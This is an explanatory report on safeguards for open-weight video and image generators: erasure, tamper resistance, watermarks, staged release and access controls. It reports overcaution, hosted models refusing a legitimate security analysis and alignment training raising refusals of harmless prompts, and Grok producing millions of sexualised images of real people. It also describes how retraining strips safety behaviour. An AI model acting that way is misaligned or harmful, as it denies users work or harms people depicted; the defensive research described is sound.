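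### Erasing a concept after training

Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model on cleaner data. The developer trains a finished model further so that requests for an unwanted concept produce something else. This can work well on the model as released. *CleanVideo* (2026) reports results for HunyuanVideo and two versions of CogVideoX, all open video models. On one set of test prompts, unlearning reduced the share of videos containing nudity from 20–27 per cent to 1.7–7.5 per cent. A check on unrelated prompts showed that the smaller CogVideoX had not simply begun to produce static or broken videos.

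Other methods do more damage. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) compares three of them on the smaller CogVideoX, using ten everyday objects such as churches and parachutes. The original model produced a recognisable object 56 per cent of the time.

| Method | Object still recognisable | Image-quality score |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.2% | 0.55 |
| NegPrompt, which adds an instruction about what to avoid | 26.9% | 0.51 |
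| SAFREE, which steers the model while it runs | 14.6% | 0.45 |
| T2VUnlearning, which changes the weights | 7.4% | 0.39 |

Methods that erased more also reduced video quality more. Some of this loss may be unavoidable if the quality scores come from videos that were supposed to show the erased objects. The ranking is still awkward for open developers, because T2VUnlearning is the only one of the three methods that a downloader can't leave switched off.

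A low rate on ordinary prompts also doesn't prove that the model has lost the concept. In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) looked for traces of erased objects, nudity and celebrities in three video models, including a version of Wan. They did this without changing the weights, so anything they recovered must already have been in the model. All three erasure methods left something to recover, although the one that changed the weights left the least. They also found that an erased concept could be absent from a video's opening frames and gradually return later. A test that looks at frames one by one can miss this.

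People can even undo erasure by accident. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) used four methods to erase either Van Gogh's style or golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the models on images of other things. Of the eight combinations of method and concept, one failed to erase the concept even before fine-tuning. The concept returned during fine-tuning in three others and stayed erased in four. In the worst case, golf balls came back after fine-tuning on only 50 images.

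They then tried a hardening step that takes about six minutes and limits which directions the weights can move in. In the one case where Van Gogh's style had returned, hardening kept the share of images in which a classifier recognised it to a peak of 28.6 per cent, just under the 30 per cent that the researchers counted as a return. For golf balls, hardening delayed the return in one case and made no difference in the other. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, observed that fine-tuning barely changes some parts of the network, and that these parts tend to drift back towards the original model. Their method makes the erasure in other parts, and they report that it then lasts longer under several kinds of fine-tuning.

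### Resisting deliberate retraining

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest resistance to fine-tuning that Kamachee and colleagues cite for an image model. Its method alternates between two kinds of training on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted concept, and the other keeps ordinary images intact. The researchers then fine-tuned the protected model on explicit images for up to 2,500 steps. It continued to produce noise or failed pictures, but could still learn harmless subjects.

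Results for artistic styles were weaker. The protected model blocked Van Gogh's style completely until about step 600, while a model with ordinary erasure had relearned it by step 100. After step 600, the protected model began to copy individual training pictures but still could not apply the style to a new subject.

The protected model scored about as well as the original on image quality for unrelated subjects, while an earlier method called IMMA reduced quality much more. But Abdalla and colleagues protected against only one concept at a time, and their attacks used small sets of images. They also acknowledge that quality may suffer where safe and unsafe images look alike, which is a serious problem for a model meant to generate images of people but not nudity.

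Later work gives reason to doubt that such results hold against a determined attacker. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four immunisation methods, including IMMA but not GIFT. Protection fell sharply when the attack differed even modestly from the one the defender had prepared for, and in many cases the model relearned the harmful ability almost as well as an unprotected one.

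Research on language models has found similar limits. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences on four models, and harmfulness rose in all 72 runs as the same attack continued. Most of the defences delayed harmful fine-tuning but did not prevent it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) proposes a new defence for language models and also concludes that it slows harmful fine-tuning.

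A delay can still deter casual users, but the benefit shrinks if one skilled person retrains the model and shares the result. The 2,500-step figure comes from a 2022 image model. Most of this research has used image models, and there seems to be no comparable figure yet for a current video model.

### Testing the model that users will make

A standard safety test gives the model prompts and examines the output. That suits a hosted model, since users can usually only prompt it. For an open model, *TamperBench* (2026) warns that testing only the original can make the safeguards look more resilient than they are. Much of the abuse involves variants that other people have fine-tuned, so the developer needs to find out how its model behaves after attempts to make it harmful, and to do so before release, while it can still withhold the weights.

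OpenAI set a precedent in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight text models. Before release, it assessed how well they would resist tampering. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Leading open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new capabilities relevant to biological risk, and published the weights.

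The comparison with other open models made this partly a test of marginal risk, meaning the risk added beyond that of models people could already download. OpenAI still had to decide how much added risk was acceptable. The test also concerned text and biology, so a video developer would have to design its own version, which could measure how much retraining restores an ability the developer has removed. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the developer would need a legal stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did, and a stand-in may be easier or harder to relearn than CSAM itself.

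The result also depends on how long the test runs. A model that withstands 500 steps of retraining may fail at 1,000, and the attacker chooses when to stop. *A Few Steps Further* therefore recommends that researchers measure results throughout the attack and run the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. Many researchers don't test resistance to retraining at all. *TEA* (2026), which introduces a new erasure method for image models, explicitly leaves this test to future work.

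Developers of video models disclose even less. Kamachee and colleagues checked the technical reports and licences of the ten open model families in their study for disclosures about safeguards relevant to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

| Subject | Families that mention it | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Training data filtering | 4 of 10 | Less than a paragraph each |
| Fine-tuning, unlearning or tamper resistance | 1 of 10 (Nvidia's Cosmos) | A paragraph or more |
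| Safety tests | 1 of 10 (CogVideoX) | Less than a paragraph |
| Safety tests after hostile fine-tuning | None | – |
| Staged release | None | – |
| NCII in the licence | 5 of 10 | A paragraph or more in three |

Developers were most likely to mention a licence term, which is easy to write but which they can hardly enforce against someone using the model at home. The survey covers only documents in English, although several of the developers are Chinese, and a company may do more than it reports. Still, a regulator or hosting platform could not learn from the published reports how these models behave after retraining.

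### Watermarks and labels

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the picture or sound, while a metadata label is information attached to the file. A separate program can add either one as the model generates its output, but anyone who runs an open model can leave that program out, just as they can leave out a filter.

A developer can instead train the model so that its output carries the watermark without a separate program. The watermark then appears even when users don't bother to switch marking on. Tse and colleagues conclude, however, that people who have the weights can also strip or get around these watermarks. They don't say how much retraining a watermark typically survives, so there is less evidence on the durability of watermarks than on whether erased concepts stay erased. In both cases, though, the developer has trained a behaviour into the weights, and further training can wear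 it away. Honest users who fine-tune a model for their own purposes might therefore weaken its watermark without knowing it.

A platform that finds a mark can therefore label the video as AI-made with some confidence, but it can't assume that an unmarked video is real, since the people most intent on deception have the most reason to remove the mark. Investigators may still be able to trace unmarked material. The study that linked two-thirds of the AI-made sexual videos on one forum to Wan used a commercial detector, which looks for signs that a model leaves unintentionally.

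A developer of an open model can comply with a legal duty to mark output, such as the one in EU law, by building in a mark and switching it on by default. But the developer can't guarantee that the mark will remain after someone else alters the model.

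## Does releasing a model in stages make it safer?

Few safeguards are sure to last once other people can retrain a model, so a developer has to learn most of what it needs to know before it publishes the weights. In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and checks the results before each new step. A stage makes the release safer only if it produces useful information, such as evidence of an unexpected kind of misuse or a fault that the developer can still fix, or if it gives defenders time to prepare.

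*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists staged release among the controls that large developers should prioritize. Tse and colleagues reserve it for models in the middle of their risk scale. They would let a developer publish the weights immediately if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after hostile retraining, and would have the developer suspend the release if the model crosses a red line. Stages have no standard length. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

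### A ladder for a video model

Kamachee and colleagues surveyed ten open video model families and found no report of a staged release for any of them, so there is no established pattern to copy. One possible staged release has six steps.

| Step | What the developer can learn | What should stop the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Whether the model depicts real people on request, and how much retraining restores an ability the developer removed | A short, cheap retraining run restores it |
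| Selected testers | Which faults staff missed, and whether detection software recognises the model's clips | A serious fault has no fix, or detectors miss most clips |
| Hosted service | What the public tries to make, and how often the filters fail | Users keep making sexual or fraudulent clips of real people |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What customers train the model to do | Harmless training weakens the safeguards |
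| Partial weights (a smaller model, or one with parts missing) | What variants people share, and how fast they rebuild the missing parts | Abusive variants spread faster than hosting sites remove them |
| Full weights | How people use and change the complete model | Nothing can; the findings only help with the next model |

The developer can reverse any of the first four steps but not the last two, so the hardest test should come before the developer releases partial weights. A good record as a hosted service isn't enough to pass it, because users of the service could not retrain the model. Hosted fine-tuning provides better evidence, since customers change the model while the developer can still see what they do. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected safety tests whenever the mode of release changes.

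### GPT-2 and the image generators

OpenAI released its text model GPT-2 in stages, from smallest to largest. It announced the model in February 2019 and published a version with 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, then one with 774 million and finally the full model with 1.5 billion. The full model's weights came out 264 days after the announcement, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) reports that OpenAI hoped the staged release would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

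OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at each step, so it could look for misuse of a weaker open model before releasing a stronger one, which isn't possible when the earlier stage is only hosted. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI reported minimal evidence of misuse, and said that its research partnerships and the model's beneficial uses also made it more confident about publishing the larger versions. It may have found little misuse because its caution worked, because GPT-2 was too weak to help propagandists much, or because people misused the model where OpenAI couldn't see them.

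In April 2022, OpenAI instead offered its image generator DALL-E 2 as a hosted service and widened access by admitting people from a waiting list. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion four months later, after a beta test, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the testers had tried to make intimate images of real people. In September, a new technique called DreamBooth let users teach an image model what someone looks like from three to five photographs, which made private individuals easier to target.

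The two releases show how little one developer's caution can delay access to a technology when another developer doesn't wait. They can't show that opening a model gradually works, because OpenAI never released DALL-E 2's weights and the two companies filtered their training data differently. A longer beta test of Stable Diffusion might not have helped much, because testers who could only type prompts would not have learned how few photographs it takes to teach the model a face. They might have learned this if they had been able to fine-tune the model.

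### Staged releases in 2026

Anthropic used a restricted stage mainly to give defenders time. In April 2026 it limited its new closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, because the model was so much better at hacking than its predecessors. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (June 2026) judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much better it was in practice at discovering them. On 9 June, after about two months of restricted access, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could still have restricted access again after the release because it had kept the weights.

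Z.AI allowed much less time before publishing its model's weights, which it could not undo. On 14 August it warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened hosted access, and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their most capable hacking models. Testers can find glaring faults in a model in two weeks, but most organisations would struggle to find and fix the flaws in their own software and test the fixes in that time.

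Moonshot AI offered its multimodal model Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and published its weights eleven days later, on 27 July. It had announced the approximate publication date in advance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to test the model's hacking skills once the weights were public, which was too late for the results to influence the release. A hosted period doesn't work as a check if the developer fixes the publication date in advance and attaches no conditions to it.

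Meta first offered Muse Spark, a multimodal model, as a hosted service in April. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta declined to publish the weights at the time, citing safety concerns. Tenten dates version 1.1 to 9 July and version 1.2 to 5 August. Meta said on 10 August that it would open version 1.2 and released the weights on 15 October, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. The hosted stage for version 1.2 lasted 71 days.

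*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) says that the open version received extra safety training and met Meta's own release thresholds. Meta promised the full evaluation report for later, so outsiders could not examine it before the weights were public. Meta also did not say what it had learned from hosted use. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had competitive reasons to publish, since it wanted to set itself apart from closed American rivals and challenge open Chinese models. The hosted stage may have made the release safer, but Meta has published little evidence that it did.

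Meta has been more cautious with image generation, offering its generator, Muse Image, to developers through a hosted API at one cent an image. Alibaba's video generator Wan 2.2 has open weights, but *VTR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well video models draw written words, lists Wan 3.0 as proprietary. People often use Wan for abuse, so it matters whether the newest version stays hosted. Alibaba may be staging the release, or it may simply earn more by selling access. Sand.ai's MAGI-2 is a clearer case of staged release, because the video model is hosted now and the company has promised to publish its weights. The promise doesn't specify what finding, if any, would make Sand.ai withhold them.

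### What six months of waiting buys

While a developer delays a release, rivals may publish open models with similar capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate is based on the open model GLM-5.2, which did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On a longer simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. For AI capabilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates a lag of four to eight months.

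Suppose a developer hosts a new model for *T* months before it publishes the weights, and a rival publishes an equally capable open model after *L* months. People can download a model of that quality as soon as either company publishes. Compared with immediate publication, the wait therefore delays them by

min(*T*, *L*)

The table applies this to a wait of six months.

| Developer's position at launch | Rival's open model arrives after | Delay gained | Waiting that adds no delay |
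|---|---|---|---|
| At the frontier, rivals trail by 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| At the frontier, rivals trail by 7 months | 7 months | 6 months | None |
| 3 months behind the frontier, rivals trail it by 4 | 1 month | 1 month | 5 months |
| 3 months behind the frontier, rivals trail it by 7 | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Level with an existing open model | Already available | None | 6 months |

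A developer can still use the months in the last column to find faults in its own model, but by then holding the model back no longer keeps the ability from the public.

The lag also depends on which developer is waiting. AISI's estimate rests largely on GLM-5.2. If Z.AI had held that model back, AISI would have had to measure the lag using the next-best open model, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attack than a closed model released seven months earlier. The leading open developer can therefore gain more by waiting than the four-to-seven-month range suggests, while a developer in the middle of the field gains very little. AISI also warns that its estimate can't be used to predict how quickly open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

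Delay helps only if defenders use it. Commey calculates the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before an adversary obtains a similar model and before the public release:

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *τ* is the length of the restricted stage. Defenders take 1/*μ* on average to put protection in place, and adversaries take 1/*λ* on average to find a substitute. The formula assumes that each side's daily chance of finishing, if it hasn't already, stays constant.

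If adversaries need 5.5 months on average, the midpoint of AISI's range, then in a six-month stage defenders who need three months on average have a 62 per cent chance of finishing first, and those who need a year have a 25 per cent chance. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. A one-year stage then succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and making it longer barely helps. Using AISI's lag as the adversaries' average time is a simplification, because a skilled adversary may steal the weights or buy access through an intermediary long before a rival publishes an open model.

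Defenders can fix a security flaw by installing a patch, but they have no equivalent fix for fake intimate images. Detection firms can train their software on clips from the hosted model, and platforms can prepare to remove such clips, but neither step protects a teenager whose classmates share a fake in a private chat.

### The lag for video

No one seems to have estimated how many months open image and video models lag behind closed ones, though closed video models score higher. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) found that their overall quality was generally much better. *What-If World* (2026) gave each model one starting image and two different prompts, then checked whether the two videos differed in the right way. Closed models averaged 43.1 per cent and open ones 27.8 per cent. These scores can't be converted directly into months, partly because the models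 differ in age. The open group included Wan 2.2, from July 2025, and the closed group included Google's Veo 3.1, from October.

Release dates give a rough measure of how far open models lag behind closed ones. *Sci-VBench* (2026), which tests video models on scientific subjects, used OpenAI's closed Sora 2, released in September 2025, to make 15-second clips at 1280 by 720 pixels. It also used the open model LTX-2, released four months later, to make clips of the same length at 1536 by 1024. Length and resolution are probably easier to match than realism, so the lag in realism may be longer.

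Several things could make the lag for video shorter than for hacking. *Alice v1* (2026) attributes the quality gap mainly to training methods rather than to the size of models or their training data. If that is right, small teams could close much of the gap by refining existing open models. Its developers did this with distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, although their model makes no sound and loses quality in clips longer than 30 seconds. A hosted stage can even help rivals catch up, because they can train on the hosted model's clips. Hardware is also less of an obstacle than with a model such as Kimi K3, for which Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors.

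Open models could also fall further behind closed ones if companies such as Alibaba offer their best generators only as hosted services, because fewer strong models would then be open.

Some kinds of abuse do not require a frontier model. A person who wants to make a sexual video of a classmate only needs a model that can make the victim recognisable, and people already use Wan for this. Holding back a slightly better model for six months would do little to prevent such abuse. A delay could achieve more if the new model can do something harmful that no open model can yet do.

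### Cost, rivals and stages that never end

Staging is expensive for small developers. A hosted service needs servers, filters and people to review abuse, and a university group may have none of these. Staging also makes other researchers wait for the weights. To reduce these burdens, Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and only simplified checks for models well below that level. A small academic video model could then skip the hosted stages, provided that neither the original nor a retrained version adds much risk.

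Delay can also hurt defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. According to Commey, the response team first tried hosted commercial models, which refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack code. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to finish the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events. Z.AI had released that model only the month before, so if the release had been delayed by six months, the team would have needed a different model.

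Some developers object that waiting is pointless when their rivals don't wait. The table shows that this is true if an equal open model already exists, but much less so if the developer is several months ahead. The value of waiting also depends on who would misuse the model. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards did best in 44 per cent of them, a restricted stage followed by release in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent.

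These percentages are not probabilities, because the assumptions are illustrative and the results changed a lot when Commey varied their ranges. The more useful result is that permanent control did best more often when there was more opportunistic misuse, meaning misuse by people who would act only if the model were easy to get. It did best in 2.5 per cent of the cases with the least such misuse and in 38 per cent of those with the most. Much of the abuse involving intimate images is opportunistic, which is a reason to be more cautious with image and video generators than with models whose main danger comes from skilled attackers, who can often get what they need elsewhere.

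Critics also fear that a temporary restriction will become permanent. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the original decision to withhold it as the start of the company's retreat from fully open releases. Commey points out that a company earns subscription revenue and collects data from a hosted model whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. A company may also be tempted to publish early to make its model the industry standard, even though other people are harmed by its misuse.

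A developer can answer both suspicions by stating, before the first stage begins, what evidence would let it move to the next stage and when it will decide. Commey suggests tying each stage to results such as tested patches. For a video model, the results could include a detector that works on its clips and a completed test of hostile retraining. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early testers, so that they can publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. Some staged releases should still never end in open weights. If an hour of retraining is enough to make a video model produce intimate images of real people, the developer should keep it hosted.

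## How do access controls work, and where do they fail?

A developer that keeps a video model on its own servers still has to decide who may use it, for what, and what to do about people who break the rules. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, describes this kind of control as letting people use a model as a tool without giving them enough information to build an altered copy. It can be compared to a keycard that opens only some rooms in a building, or to the screening that DNA-printing laboratories do before they fill each order.

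Shevlane separates use controls, which govern who uses the model and how, from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop people from removing those limits. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illness could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away those who want a diagnosis. Either measure can fail once users have the weights.

Holding back one piece of a published model is a poor compromise. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the final piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. A hosted service lets the developer allow some uses and not others. OpenAI classed some uses of its text model GPT-3 as generally safe, forbade others, and said it would judge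 the rest case by case. It could also block customers who broke the rules, and change the rules later.

### Seven controls and their errors

Any control on an image or video generator can fail in two ways. It can let an abusive request through, which harms the person depicted, who usually isn't a customer. It can also block a legitimate request, which leaves the user without the image or video they wanted.

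| Control | How abuse gets past it | Honest people it burdens |
|---|---|---|
| Account and identity checks | A user gives a false identity, or misuses the model under a real one | People without documents or a bank card, or with good reason to stay anonymous |
| Request screening | The user rewords the request or makes it in small steps | Artists, doctors and teachers whose subject resembles abuse |
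| Consent checks for a face or voice | The user ticks a box, or submits a recording of someone else | Satirists, and families of patients who can no longer record a sample |
| Output screening | The software misjudges the image, or can't tell that the subject is real | Users whose swimwear or medical pictures look sexual |
| Rate limits | One image is enough to do harm | Businesses and researchers who need many images |
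| Logging | Staff see the abuse after the user has saved the image | Everyone whose prompts and photographs the operator keeps |
| Suspension | The user opens another account | Users whom a faulty filter flagged |

Requests are hard to screen partly because abusers often ask for something short of nudity. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) analysed about 50,000 conversations in which people asked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, for images. Of the requests for intimate images of people who had not consented, 60 per cent were for more revealing clothing, 54 per cent for a sexualised outfit and 42 per cent for less clothing or more nudity, with many falling into more than one category. A filter for words such as "naked" would miss many of these requests.

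About 3 per cent of the conversations produced such an image. Suppose 3 per cent of requests to another service are abusive, and its filter catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly blocking 2 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, the filter misses 150 abusive ones and blocks 1,940 legitimate ones, so about two in five of the requests it blocks are legitimate. The operator can make the filter stricter, but then it blocks more legitimate requests.

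Refusals that developers train into a model can also block harmless requests. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a Swiss open model on prompts that sound harmful but mostly aren't. The smaller version refused 3.6 per cent of them before alignment training and 81.5 per cent afterwards, though some of the prompts did warrant refusal.

Consent checks could spare honest users some of these refusals, because they address what is wrong with the image. Most voice-cloning services accept the user's word that the speaker has consented. A service could instead choose a random sentence, ask the speaker to read it aloud, and compare the recording with the voice to be cloned. An old recording would fail this check, but a fraudster might pass it by faking the sentence with an open voice model. Even a genuine recording doesn't show which uses the person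 agreed to, since someone who lets a friend put them in a birthday video hasn't agreed to appear in a sexual one.

Rate limits help most when filters already block most attempts. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a user needs roughly 3,000 attempts to be fairly sure of one success. A limit of 50 images a day spreads those attempts over two months, which gives the operator time to notice. If most attempts succeed, a limit won't stop someone who wants one picture.

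### Grok's image editor

In December 2025, xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence) gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). People on X could ask Grok, at no charge, to alter a photograph that somebody else had posted. The Grok account posted the result publicly, so the abuser didn't need to find an audience.

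The non-profit AI Forensics (2026), the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, each measured what followed. Oh's count appears in The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). CCDH took a random sample, described in The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, and estimated that Grok had created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days (The Daily Aus, *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*).

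| Who counted | Period | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | About half showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh | 24 hours on 5–6 January | Images posted by the Grok account | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | About 65% were sexualised, or an estimated 3 million in all |

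CCDH's total amounts to roughly 11,000 images an hour, well above Oh's figure, so the hourly rate depends on the dates and on what each researcher counted as sexual. Both figures are far higher than those for the five other leading websites for such images, which averaged 79 an hour in Oh's count.

The 3 per cent in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* is far lower than the shares in the table. That study counted conversations, not images, and looked for non-consensual intimate imagery, whereas a picture of someone in minimal attire could show a willing adult or a person who doesn't exist. It found such imagery throughout the period it covered, so the problem wasn't limited to a single week.

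Estimates for children are less certain. CCDH scaled up from its sample to estimate about 23,000 images of child sexual abuse in eleven days. AI Forensics found that 2 per cent of the images it examined showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but it relied on an AI model to judge their ages.

### What the company changed

On 8 January, X restricted Grok's image tools to paying users. This significantly reduced the number of images, according to a New York Times article in a U.S. House of Representatives (2026) hearing record. Payment tells the operator more about who its users are, but Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable". In mid-January, X said it would stop anyone from asking the Grok account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. After that, Grok mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis, but it still produced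 images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The changes had a large effect on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) puts the share of images showing minimal attire below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. But X had not extended the restrictions to Grok's separate app and website, where users could generate much more explicit images.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other. *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* reports that the chatbot produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82 per cent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) about two weeks later. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable.

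The reporters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every one. That is a large difference between hosted services, but the test was small. Even if a rival had refused all 98 prompts, its true failure rate could have been as high as 3 per cent. The reporters also asked openly for abusive images, and users who disguise their requests might succeed more often.

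Several facts suggest the company had put little effort into its controls. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as EU law requires, but none assessed Grok. Virginia alleges that the model's standing instructions included "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" don't necessarily mean a person is underage. The company, however, said in a statement quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) that it had acted promptly to tighten protections, and that it acts against offending accounts and notifies the police.

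xAI had kept the weights, so it could have used all of the controls in the table above before launch. Closed weights protected people only once the company used the controls that hosting made possible. But the speed of the change on X is also evidence for hosting. A developer that had published an equally permissive image editor could not have cut its abusive output so sharply within three weeks.

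### Investigations without verdicts

Some governments got results by blocking Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it temporarily. The Philippines announced on 21 January that it would restore access after xAI promised to remove the image-manipulation tools (Cyprus Mail, *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026). Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop Grok from spreading fake sexual content. California's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January (Digital Policy Alert, *California Attorney General investigation into xAI*, 2026). In February, French authorities searched X's Paris offices and summoned its owner, Elon Musk, for questioning (Security Boulevard, *French Police Raid X Paris Office, Summon Musk Over Grok Deepfakes*, 2026).

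Formal cases have taken much longer. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened one on 12 January and can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By 14 October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had made no findings (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January, and it was still pending in early December. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in late 2025, but that fine followed a two-year investigation of other breaches, including X's blue check marks (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

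Data-protection regulators are looking at the use of people's photographs. Britain's ICO (2026) opened investigations of X and xAI on 3 February, and its Irish counterpart followed two weeks later on behalf of the EU (Kapoor, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued under consumer-protection laws on 23 November, and Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

In Britain, a control can also depend on where the chatbot appears. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the Online Safety Act covers AI images that people share on a social network, but not a chatbot that deals only with its own user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed its new ban on "nudification" tools, which began to apply in December 2026, or should first have enforced the rules it already had.

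### Gates on the weights

A developer can share a model's weights only with recipients it approves. Meta did this in February 2023 with its first LLaMA text model, but somebody posted the weights on a public forum about a week later. A developer can also encrypt weights so that they work only with a secret key, or issue keys that expire. Shevlane expects these protections to be less secure than hosting the model.

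Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, has a much lighter gate. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre led the project, which published models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The models accept text, images and sound but reply only in text. Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading them from Hugging Face. Xu and colleagues say the gate records that acceptance and lets the project send updates to the people who deploy the model. They mention no review of who is applying or why.

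This gate works best for users who intend to follow the project's policy. A hospital that downloads Apertus learns which uses the policy forbids and can hear about a corrected version. Someone who plans to ignore the policy can accept it anyway, or get the files from another user, because Apache 2.0 allows redistribution.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can remove the models' safety behaviour, and they regard the models' limited abilities as the main defence against malicious use. They therefore made versions of each release candidate with the refusals removed. They and outside evaluators tested how useful these would be for purposes such as building weapons or sexually abusing children. A bad enough result could have stopped the release, so this test could prevent more harm than the access gate.

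Only requiring users to accept a usage policy seems reasonable for a model that can't produce pictures or voices. It would offer very little protection for a video generator, because a teenager who wants to make a fake of a classmate can accept the policy as easily as anyone else.

### Licences and excluded regions

Developers can also set conditions in the licence. A use-based licence lets people run and change a model but forbids certain purposes, such as making intimate images without consent. Other licences exclude whole regions. Meta's 2024 terms for Llama 3.2 withheld the vision models from people living in the European Union and companies based there, although Europeans could still use products built with them. Tencent's licence for its video model HunyuanVideo doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

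Licence terms are hard to enforce against an individual. The developer has to learn what someone did on a private computer, identify them, and pay for a lawsuit, possibly abroad. It has little reason to do this when someone else suffered the harm. The victim has a stronger reason, but usually can't sue under the licence because they aren't a party to it.

The legal basis for enforcing terms of use is also uncertain, because it isn't settled whether copyright protects weights produced by an automated training process. If it doesn't, the developer may need to show that the user agreed to a contract. A download gate that records acceptance would help prove this, but only against the person who accepted, not against someone who got a copy from that person.

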